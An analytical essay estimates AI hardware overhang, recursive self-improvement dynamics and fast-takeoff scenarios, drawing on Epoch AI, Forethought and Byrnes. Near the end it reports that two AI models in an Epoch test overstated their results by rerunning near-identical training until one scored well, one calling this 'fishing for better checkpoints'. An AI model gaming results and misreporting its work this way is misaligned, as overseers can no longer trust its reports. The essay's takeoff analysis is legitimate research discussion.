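Once somebody has a finished program, making another copy takes no longer than copying a file. The number of copies that can run at once then depends on how many computers there are. The size of a hardware overhang, a stock of computers much larger than one copy needs, is a simple division:

copies at human speed = available FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s that one copy needs

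Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), pointed out that owners of spare hardware could also use it to run an AI at faster than human speed. In this formula, one copy running at ten times human speed counts as ten copies.

### The stock of AI chips

One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025. New chips take months to install, so probably only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

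Those chips could do 2.4 to 3.2 × 10^22 operations a second at peak, but real programs achieve less. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* compares its calculations with 111 test runs of a large language model and finds that Nvidia's chips reach about 65% of their rated speed when arithmetic is the limit, but only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth when memory is. So 10^22 useful FLOP/s is a cautious round figure for the total. It is also a year old, and the stock of chips tripled in 2025, with Epoch AI expecting similar growth in 2026.

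Memory also limits the number of copies. The H100 has 80 GB, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so the chips running at the end of 2025 had about 10^18 bytes in total. The next table divides both totals by what one copy might need. The number of copies that could run is the smaller of the values in the last two columns.

| One copy's arithmetic (FLOP/s) | One copy's memory | Copies by arithmetic | Copies by memory |
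|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 100 GB | 10 million | 10 million |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 50 TB, for the strength of every synapse | 10 million | 20,000 |
| 10^14 (Byrnes) | 10 GB | 100 million | 100 million |
| 10^10 (reference desktop) | 0.5 GB | 1 trillion | 2 billion |

Ten million copies working around the clock would do the work of over 40 million full-time employees, compared with the roughly 30 million software engineers in the world today. Each copy would work more than four times as many hours as a full-time employee.

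Memory cuts the total by a factor of 500 for a program that fits on the reference desktop. At peak, one H100 does as much arithmetic as 200,000 of these desktops, but its memory holds only 160 copies of a 0.5 GB program. That leaves two billion copies, or about one for every four people alive. A program this small also wouldn't need AI chips, since nearly every phone and personal computer in use today is more powerful than the reference desktop.

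Copies need less memory if they share parameters. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, whose trillion parameters take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. A rack of 72 chips can serve about 870 users at once from one set of parameters, with about 0.28 GB more for each user's conversation. The total is about 750 GB, whereas 870 separate sets of parameters would take up 435 TB.

Copies can share parameters only while the parameters stay the same. Byrnes thinks real AGI must keep learning as it works, and if each copy changed its own parameters, each would need its own memory. The table's last column assumes separate memory for each copy.

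Memory bandwidth also limits the number of copies. Epoch AI puts the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped at 68 to 75 million TB/s. That is enough for about 14 billion copies at the reference desktop's 5 GB/s each, so memory size is the tighter limit. But Cannell calculated that running the brain's synapses directly would take 10^14 bytes a second, which would reduce the number to about 700,000. Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold over the same year.

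Existing language models provide a check that doesn't depend on the brain. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's newest generation of chips, about 40% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6. Each user would get at least 35 tokens a second, about ten times the speed of speech, so the chips could serve at most 14 million to 570 million users at once. The low end is for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, as when an AI agent works on a large piece of software. Kimi K2.6 is not human-level AI, but the same chips could serve about as many users with a human-level program of similar size and design.

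### Chips that are already busy

Few of these chips are idle. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a given model grew 3.4-fold. In November 2026, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The chips' owners would have to stop some other work to run millions of copies of a new program.

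They would probably have good reason to, because a program that can do skilled work would earn more than most of what the chips do now, and the chips could run it without any new factory being built. Companies also rent computing capacity to rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second data centre, for up to $15 billion a year.

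This deal gives a rough cost per copy. Each H100-equivalent costs at most $50,000 a year and, on the cautious total above, does about 7 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. A copy that needs 10^15 FLOP/s would cost about $70,000 a year, less than many companies pay an engineer. A copy that needs the 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s that Metaculus forecasters expected would cost about $21 million a year, and the chips running at the end of 2025 could run only about 33,000 such copies.

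A developer might keep the program to itself and run it on the chips it already has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used about half its computing power that year for research and training. That half could run 600,000 copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each, without reducing the computing power available to OpenAI's customers.

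### Why a late discovery could be more sudden

The size of the overhang when the program is discovered depends on what had delayed it. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a forecast, common at the time, that computers as powerful as a brain would become cheap, that they would lead to human-level AI within a few decades, and that an intelligence explosion would follow.

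Running more copies of a human-level AI might not speed up AI research proportionally. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) notes that computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Progress might depend on rare ideas and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another. Sandberg thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten.

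If hardware is the last obstacle, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine. The first AI will use nearly all the computing power they can get, so they will have to wait for more hardware before they can run many copies. The number of copies will then grow, at first, at about the pace of the chip industry. If software is the last obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find those ideas, they can run a great many copies at once, and an intelligence explosion could be sudden.

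Suppose the total computing power of existing hardware grows by a factor of g each year, and researchers find the program t years after that hardware could first run one copy. They can then start g^t copies. If computing power doubles every two years, a twenty-year wait gives about 1,000 copies. If it triples every year, as it did in 2025, a wait of just over six years gives the same number.

Sandberg concluded that people who think the software is easy to develop should expect AI early, with gradual growth at first, while people who think it is hard should expect it late, with a sharp jump. He found it difficult to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. He also thought a late jump would be more dangerous, because most societies would be unprepared and developers would be tempted to neglect safety to be first. Slowing the improvement of computers might help, but he doubted anyone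 would want to.

If human-level AI could run on a desktop computer of the early 2000s, that would be an extreme case of AI being limited by software. The hardware needed to run it would have existed for more than twenty years, and all the growth in computing power since then would count towards the overhang.

Nick Bostrom made the idea better known in *Superintelligence* (2014). He gave hardware overhang as one reason takeoff could be fast, since developers might be able to run vast numbers of copies at high speed as soon as the software reached human level. Similarly, he argued that an AI that became as clever as a person before it had read much could improve a great deal by reading the internet. Developers have already used up most of that potential gain, because they train language models on web text from the start.

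### Whether the first copy would leave room for others

Sandberg's hardware-limited case assumes that the first AI's developers can barely afford to run it. With neural networks, training strains the budget much more than running does. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP to train. If that took three months, the machines did about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The same machines could run about 130,000 copies of a program that needs 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1.3 million copies of one that needs 10^14. Even if each copy needed 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, they could run about 400. A developer that needs all its computing power for training could therefore still have an overhang when training ends.

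However, the first human-level results may come from running a model in a way that uses a great deal of compute, such as much longer chains of reasoning or many attempts at each task. In an extreme case, one copy working at human speed might need all of the world's largest AI data centre, which had about 700,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. The 10^22 FLOP/s available worldwide could then run only about twenty copies.

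The number of copies would still grow ninefold a year if the stock of chips tripled each year and the computation needed per copy fell threefold, halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, twenty copies would become about ten million in six years. That is a slow takeoff by the usual definition, though it would be extremely fast for an economy.

Byrnes doubts that the first human-level AI will need one of the largest clusters. Even if it does, he argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, people should plan now for later versions that need less hardware. He doesn't think they can count on the early AIs to solve the problem those versions pose.

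A million copies are also unlikely to be a million times as useful as one. Copies that study the same disease may all have to wait for the same clinical trial, and identical copies are likely to make the same mistakes. Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning suggests that if adding researchers hardly speeds up new ideas, adding copies of an AI researcher might not help much either. The overhang would then be least useful for AI research in the case where it is largest.

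Unlike extra people, though, spare hardware can make each AI researcher think faster, which shortens the time between experiments. It may not shorten the experiments themselves, which in AI research need the same chips as the copies. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research work, and a smaller share went to final training runs. A company that filled its data centres with AI researchers would leave them little computing power for experiments. Copies that write ordinary software or check contracts would not have this problem, and their value would depend more on demand for that work.

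### Whether building AI sooner reduces the overhang

If the overhang grows every year, finding the program earlier should make takeoff slower. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that short timelines seemed easier to coordinate and more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". At the 2025 growth rate, each year of delay triples the number of copies that could start on the first day.

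The same OpenAI post suggested that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. But OpenAI's own computing power grew about 17-fold, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

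Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argued that Altman could not cite the overhang as a reason to hurry while trying to expand the chip supply. The article's author later commented that the criticism had aged well, because OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

The criticism is fair about the number of chips. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the AI computing power running at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI credits its launch of ChatGPT with starting the boom that paid for much of the rest. A possible defence is that companies already use these chips to train and run steadily better AI, so people see the effects as they arrive and have time to adapt. This defence works if progress stays gradual. But if somebody discovers a far more efficient method, every chip that can run it becomes part of the overhang, even if it was already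 in use.

Some of the disagreement arises because "compute overhang" can also mean the difference between the computation the first AGI uses and the computation a better design would need. Building AGI early, on smaller machines, leaves less of this overhang, even if the builders then buy many chips.

Byrnes rejects Altman's argument for a different reason. He says that if one gaming PC can run human-level AI, the overhang was already enormous in 2023, so it was too late to prevent one. About 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards had been sold when he wrote, apparently most of them to individuals. He added that anyone could rent eight linked data-centre chips for less than $10 an hour, so human-level AI would still transform the world even if it needed ten times as much computation as he estimated.

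This reply is strong on government control but weaker on the speed of takeoff. At 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could support 100 million copies, hundreds of times as many as those graphics cards could. A larger workforce could still speed up change.

Altman's argument is strongest if human-level AI needs a lot of computing power. At 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s per copy, OpenAI's chips could have run only about 240 copies at the end of 2023 and about 4,000 two years later, so the date of discovery would matter a lot. If a 2003 desktop is enough, billions of copies could already run today, and finding the program a few years sooner would do little to slow takeoff.

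## Whether AI could improve itself quickly on fixed hardware

Even if nobody built another chip, AI could advance by improving its own program. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that this process would either fade out or accelerate explosively until it met some limit. It would accelerate if each improvement helped the AI find the next one sooner, and fade if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the AI's ability to find them. A steady, moderate takeoff would need the two effects to balance almost exactly, which he thought unlikely.

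The desktop claim is about how efficient a human-level program can be, which limits how much an AI could gain by rewriting itself. If no such program can be much more efficient than the brain, the gains would soon run out. But if one can run on the reference desktop, an early version that needs 10^15 FLOP/s could become 100,000 times more efficient.

### The feedback loop

When researchers make an AI program more efficient, the same chips can run more copies of it. If those copies do AI research, the extra research makes the program more efficient still. Most fields have no such loop, because better crops or computer chips do not turn into more scientists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) notes that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort, because ideas become harder to find.

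The speed of the loop depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that total is 1,000 researcher-years, and a data centre now runs 1,000 AI researchers. They work at human speed and switch to better software each time efficiency has doubled.

- If r is 1, the total has to double, which takes the 1,000 researchers one year. The chips can then run 2,000 researchers. These have to add 2,000 researcher-years for the next doubling, which again takes a year.
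- If r is 2, the total has to grow by only 41%. The first doubling of efficiency takes five months and the next takes three and a half.
- If r is 0.5, the total has to quadruple. The first doubling takes three years and the next takes six.

In general, each doubling takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, though it never stops. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold by treating improvements somewhat like infections. Each has a reproduction number, which compares how much it helps later research with how much harder that research has become. Adding chips or people speeds up progress in this model but doesn't change the reproduction number, so fast progress alone is not evidence that AI has started to drive its own improvement.

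### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. Research effort has therefore also roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort. If so, r is above 1, and AI progress would accelerate once AI could do all the research.

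Neither estimate can be precise, because measurements of efficiency differ widely. If research effort triples every year, Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold annual gain in training efficiency implies an r of 2.1. The 2.1-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for growing training budgets implies 0.7, and the 1.57-fold gain that Patel and Han found for small models implies 0.4. Progress might therefore slow down for an AI working on desktop-sized programs in conditions where it would speed up for an AI working on large ones.

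Research effort is also becoming harder to measure. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this work counts as research, effort may be growing much faster than before. In that case, r is below 1 unless efficiency gains have sped up to match.

Cunningham and colleagues also test whether AI progress already sustains itself, now that AI helps human researchers but has not replaced them. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of training raises the next model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points would have to double the productivity of AI research for progress to sustain itself, a gain of about 15% per point. They estimate a gain of only about 9% per point, based on reports of how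 much AI helps engineers, so a doubling of efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive.

The 9% is a rough figure based on what people say about their own work. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported a gain of about fourfold for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Cunningham and colleagues find these numbers hard to interpret but think the effect is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

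One company's figures could also understate the effect, because companies learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and a further 0.4 from the other's discoveries. In Burtsev's model their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so progress accelerates, although it wouldn't with either company alone.

### How many doublings are possible

The least computation that any human-level program could need sets a ceiling on efficiency. Going from 10^15 FLOP/s down to the reference desktop's 10^10 would take about seventeen doublings of efficiency. The next table shows how long they would take if r stayed the same up to the ceiling. The eight-month doubling time is the historical one that Ho and colleagues measured. The one-month doubling time illustrates what might happen if AI researchers began by working eight times as fast as people do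 now.

| r | Time for 17 doublings, compared with the first | If the first takes eight months | If the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 times | 2 years | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 8 times | 5 years | 8 months |
| 1 | 17 times | 11 years | 17 months |
| 0.7 | 450 times | 300 years | 37 years |
| 0.4 | 26 million times | 17 million years | 2 million years |

These times support Yudkowsky's view that small differences in r can matter enormously, but not his view that a moderate outcome needs an exact balance. At an r of 1.05, the seventeen doublings take 13 times as long as the first, and at 0.95 they take 23 times as long. When there is a ceiling, a loop slightly above the threshold reaches it before growth becomes explosive.

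Even a low r allows useful progress early on. At an r of 0.7, the first five doublings would take less than seven years at the historical pace and would let the same chips run 32 times as many copies.

The ceiling affects how far an explosion goes much more than how long it lasts. If Yudkowsky's 1996 home PC were enough, there would be room for 22 doublings instead of 17. With r at 1.2, the extra five would add only about 7% to the total time, because each would be so quick. If Cannell is right that the brain is nearly as efficient as possible, and human-level AI needs at least 10^14 FLOP/s, efficiency could double only about three times. Progress might still accelerate, but the same chips would end up running about ten times as many copies, compared with 100,000 times as many if an early-2000s desktop is enough.

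In practice, the AI chips running at the end of 2025 would run out of memory sooner, once the number of copies had grown about 200-fold, though spare computing power could still make each copy think faster. The limit on efficiency also doesn't limit ability, because developers who can't make a human-level program any smaller can still use the spare computing power to run a larger and more capable one.

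### Slowing down before the ceiling

The table assumes that the last doubling is no harder to find than the constant r implies. Burtsev instead assumes that research becomes much harder as a program approaches its limit. If the help from AI stays constant, the reproduction number in this model is proportional to the number of doublings left. A loop that started at 1.2 would drop to 1 after about three of the seventeen doublings, while one that started at 2 would keep accelerating for eight or nine. Burtsev chose this pattern for illustration, but the chess programs that lost so much strength at the slowest speeds suggest that something like it could happen. A major invention could raise the limit and start a new period of acceleration.

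AI may also be good at improving only some parts of a program. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program with two processes that both have to run. If each takes half the computation and AI reduces one's share by a factor of 1,000, the total falls only by about half. They expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other part.

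The time it takes to put improvements to use could also keep progress slow, even if it is accelerating. Eth and Davidson point out that training each new generation of AI could take months. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement can't be multiplied by more than the reproduction number in each development cycle, however much research is done. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and three-month cycles, the extra progress from one improvement would take almost a year to double.

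Better methods could shorten the cycle. If developers double the efficiency of training, they can train an equally good model in half the time, but then they can't use the same gain to train a better model. Engineers can also speed up the software that runs a model without retraining the model, but some of these gains are limited. In another example from Cunningham and colleagues, a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, so perfect software would only double its speed.

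### The size of a software explosion

In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how far AI could get through better software alone. They think there is about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same period. A year of progress means what AI has recently gained in a year from better software and more computing power combined.

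Training computation has been growing four- to fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold, for a combined growth of 12- to 15-fold a year. At that rate, three years of progress equal 11 or 12 doublings, and ten years equal 36 to 39. The 17 doublings that the desktop claim allows would therefore provide four to five years of progress. They might provide about nine years if the computation needed to run a model falls only with the square root of the computation needed to train it, because 17 doublings in running would then correspond to 33 in training.

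So a desktop-sized limit is low enough for the three-year explosion but may not be for the ten-year one. The ten-year explosion could still happen, because AI could also become more capable than a human without becoming smaller. For example, a million-fold gain in efficiency might turn 30,000 AI researchers that think at 30 times human speed into 30 million more capable ones that think at 120 times human speed. Estimates of where the limits lie, including those behind Forethought's odds, are mostly guesses.

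### Research needs experiments

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research requires chips to run experiments. Without them, even a million AI researchers would have to guess which of their ideas work.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one input, here research labour, can replace another, here computing power. A common formula for the output of research is:

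output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

The coefficients of one half give labour and computing power equal weight. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and computing power. The next table shows how output changes as labour grows and computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
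|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | no limit |

An elasticity well below 1 would stop a software explosion almost at once. The limit on research productivity is even lower if computing power has more weight than labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing AI models went to researchers' salaries. With a weight of one third for labour and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour would make research only 1.5 times as productive.

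An elasticity of 1 would make the explosion much harder to start. If labour and computing power have equal weight, doubling the number of AI researchers raises output by only 41%, so progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes and replies to Epoch AI's argument that labour and computing power are probably hard to substitute for each other, as inputs are in many other industries. Epoch AI cites the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing is about 0.7. But a factory worker needs a machine to make anything, while an AI researcher can get more out of an experiment by planning it better. Epoch AI conceded that it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

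Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well computing power and researchers can substitute for each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and chips changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. A company that responds by buying far more computing power per researcher is treating the two as good substitutes.

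They tried two versions of the formula and got opposite answers. In the basic version, which counts all research computing, labour and computing power appear to replace each other easily. The other version assumes that useful experiments must be close to the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the companies could not run many more experiments of that size, even with far more chips. In this version, labour can hardly replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

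The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. If better software halves the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Labour and experiments would then grow together, and progress would accelerate whenever r is above 1, regardless of the elasticity. But if each experiment has to use, say, a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run, a company with a fixed stock of chips cannot run more experiments, however good its software becomes.

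Someone looking for a program that fits on the reference desktop would have an advantage, because full-size experiments take little compute. A single H100 chip can train a model with 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens in about a day. But efficiency has improved much more slowly at this size, so each experiment may yield less improvement.

Critics of a low elasticity also apply the formula in reverse, to an imaginary AI company that has all its present researchers but whose only computer is a man with an abacus. At an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, replacing him with modern data centres could at most double the pace of research. The critics consider this absurd and conclude that a low elasticity can't hold over such a huge range of computing power.

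It could still hold for smaller changes, though, and a high elasticity measured today could fall if labour grew a thousandfold. Nobody has seen labour grow that much while the chips stayed the same. In the thirteen years after AlexNet, computing power for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold, while human labour grew by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000.

### What AI researchers could do in 2026

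The loop in the standard model starts only when AI can do research by itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

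If these tasks made up all of AI research and the agents did their 46% instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, so research could go at most 1.9 times as fast. Real projects also take months, and someone has to decide which tasks are worth doing.

The agents also use a lot of computing power. Udinmwen reports that some researchers ran up bills of $23,000 a day. That is enough to rent nearly 400 H100 chips around the clock at $2.50 per chip per hour, and the company could have used those chips for experiments.

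*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much progress AI models can make with a fixed amount of experimental computing. It compared the models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and adapting finished models. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100 for up to 40 hours of chip time. Using the same agent for everyone kept programming skill from affecting the scores.

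Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months since then. If the 2.3-fold gain carried over to the work of AI companies, it would weaken the objection about experiments, because making each experiment 2.3 times as productive is like having 2.3 times as many chips.

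Other results in *TasteVal* are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final solutions doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate, so the models mostly improved by reaching good solutions faster. Real research rarely comes with a clear score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, two models became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems this could be chance. The strongest human participants first measured how much results varied by luck and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to luck.

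Some direct evidence also suggests that thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments when it would otherwise have waited. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with computing power at 53% more total cost, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero. Models are also getting better at predicting how an experiment will turn out, which can make running it unnecessary. In accuracy, the best model was about halfway between simply guessing that the next score would equal the last one and making the best possible prediction.

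Jaffe and Sherburn then put their growth rate into the model by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directed all experiments and no research money went to people, the self-improvement loop would sustain itself under most plausible values of the model's parameters. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable values, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Experiments probably take well over 30% now, since they used around 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations, and the results depend on the assumption that skill on a single chip improves as fast as skill in a large company's research.

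The models were much weaker at inventing new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the final solutions and found none with a truly new component. Most of the better ones combined published techniques. This may be due as much to the problems as to the models, because the human experts did not invent anything new either.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a more direct test of invention. Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them for a new training method. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen it. After Epoch adjusted for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 made no real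 improvement.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would have to check such work carefully, which would use up some of the time that AI saves. The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still could not fully reproduce its gain, so the failure wasn't only due to a lack of ideas. However, the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

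Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found a similar weakness in research planning. They gave six language models the scientific literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the scientists' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This method gives no credit for good ideas that no scientist pursued, so it may underrate the models' originality.

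Some improvements to a small program may not require invention. Most of the gains that Patel and Han measured in small models came from better training data, and choosing data is one of the skills that *TasteVal* tests. Jaffe and Sherburn published an example problem, not used in the test, in which the task is to choose the best data to train a model with 33.5 million parameters, small enough to run easily on a desktop from 2003. AI may therefore already be able to speed up the first few of the seventeen doublings. But the largest gain of the past decade came from a new design, the transformer, and shrinking a program by a factor of 100,000 would probably require more inventions of that kind.

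## Whether a small project could start a sudden takeoff

In one well-known scenario, a small team finds the right program and runs it on modest hardware, and within weeks the program surpasses everyone else. AI researchers call this a "brain in a box in a basement". The scenario can only happen if human-level AI needs little hardware, but that isn't enough, because large companies would benefit from low hardware needs too.

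If one copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s, a team with one good gaming card can run one copy. OpenAI could have run about 12 million copies on the chips it had at the end of 2025. If the team's capacity doubled every week, it would take about 24 weeks to match that. To catch up within a month, it would have to double about every 30 hours.

The team would therefore need a method that large companies don't have and can't copy in the meantime. It would have to bring a very large gain at once, since a modest one would leave the team far behind. The team would also have to grow without much help from suppliers of chips, data and money, who might refuse, raise their prices or work out what it had found.

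### Byrnes's case for the basement

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a version of this scenario ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). Byrnes doesn't expect language models ever to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, whatever developers add to them. Groups of people can do this, so some algorithm can too, and he thinks nobody has discovered it yet.

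Byrnes expects researchers to find the missing idea, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", by studying the cortex. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers each, and he thinks nearly all of it runs a single learning algorithm that starts with no knowledge. The algorithm can't be very long, because the human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. It is also very general, since people with much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors invented farming, computers and rockets.

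He still expects one gaming card to be enough to run such an AI, and guesses that people could train it with a thousandth of the computation that companies used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so training this AI would take about 2 × 10^22. Ten H100 chips could do that in a little over three weeks at peak speed, close to his estimate of a couple of weeks. He also suggests that one gaming card could train the AI in many months, but an RTX 4090 would need more than seven years for 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Training it on one card in many months would require cutting the computation to about a tenth of that.

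Byrnes thinks that once a brain-like AI did anything impressive, researchers would need between zero and 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. His reason is that such an AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Getting to human level this way would be hard, but the same process could then continue past it. Language models gain most of their ability by imitating human text, which brings them quickly towards human level but helps them less beyond it.

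Researchers could also give the AI more artificial neurons than a brain has, run it faster and combine what different copies had learned. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers, whose details would make more sense once somebody understood the main algorithm. Byrnes expects AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most. This could even happen within a single training run.

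Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Yudkowsky has strongly emphasized AI becoming good at AI research. Byrnes replies that an AI that good at AI research would already be superhuman at most other things, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of the takeoff.

The argument is weakest where it infers a short development time from a simple algorithm. One commenter replied that the core of a modern language model would fit into a 30-page guide, yet people needed many years of research to develop it. The genome's small size is good evidence that a fairly short description of a learning method exists, but we can infer little from it about how many separate discoveries people must make to find that method, or how useful the method would be with some of them missing.

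### Why nobody has found the method yet

In 2025 Byrnes argued that a much better method could still be undiscovered, even though companies have spent billions of dollars on AI research. He gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize. He suggested that a proof could be elegant and still take people a very long time to find.

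In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with the AI model Claude. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), the proof takes up 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. A short proof may still exist, but the first one was complex and came from a very well-funded AI company using its own model.

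Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines or programming tools, and not to discover the new method. The proof makes this less certain. If AI does discover it, large companies have an advantage because they can run the most AI researchers. However, the models that Epoch AI tested in 2026 were still poor at inventing new training methods.

Large companies are also looking for new designs. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman as betting that researchers will find another design that is as big an improvement over the transformer as the transformer was over the LSTM.

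### Whether a worse version would come first

The most detailed reply in the comments on Byrnes's post is that an incomplete version of the new method would come first and need far more computing power. If it were a thousand times less efficient than the finished version, each copy would need 10^17 FLOP/s, which would cost about $7 million a year at the price Anthropic agreed to pay for xAI's chips. Training it would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

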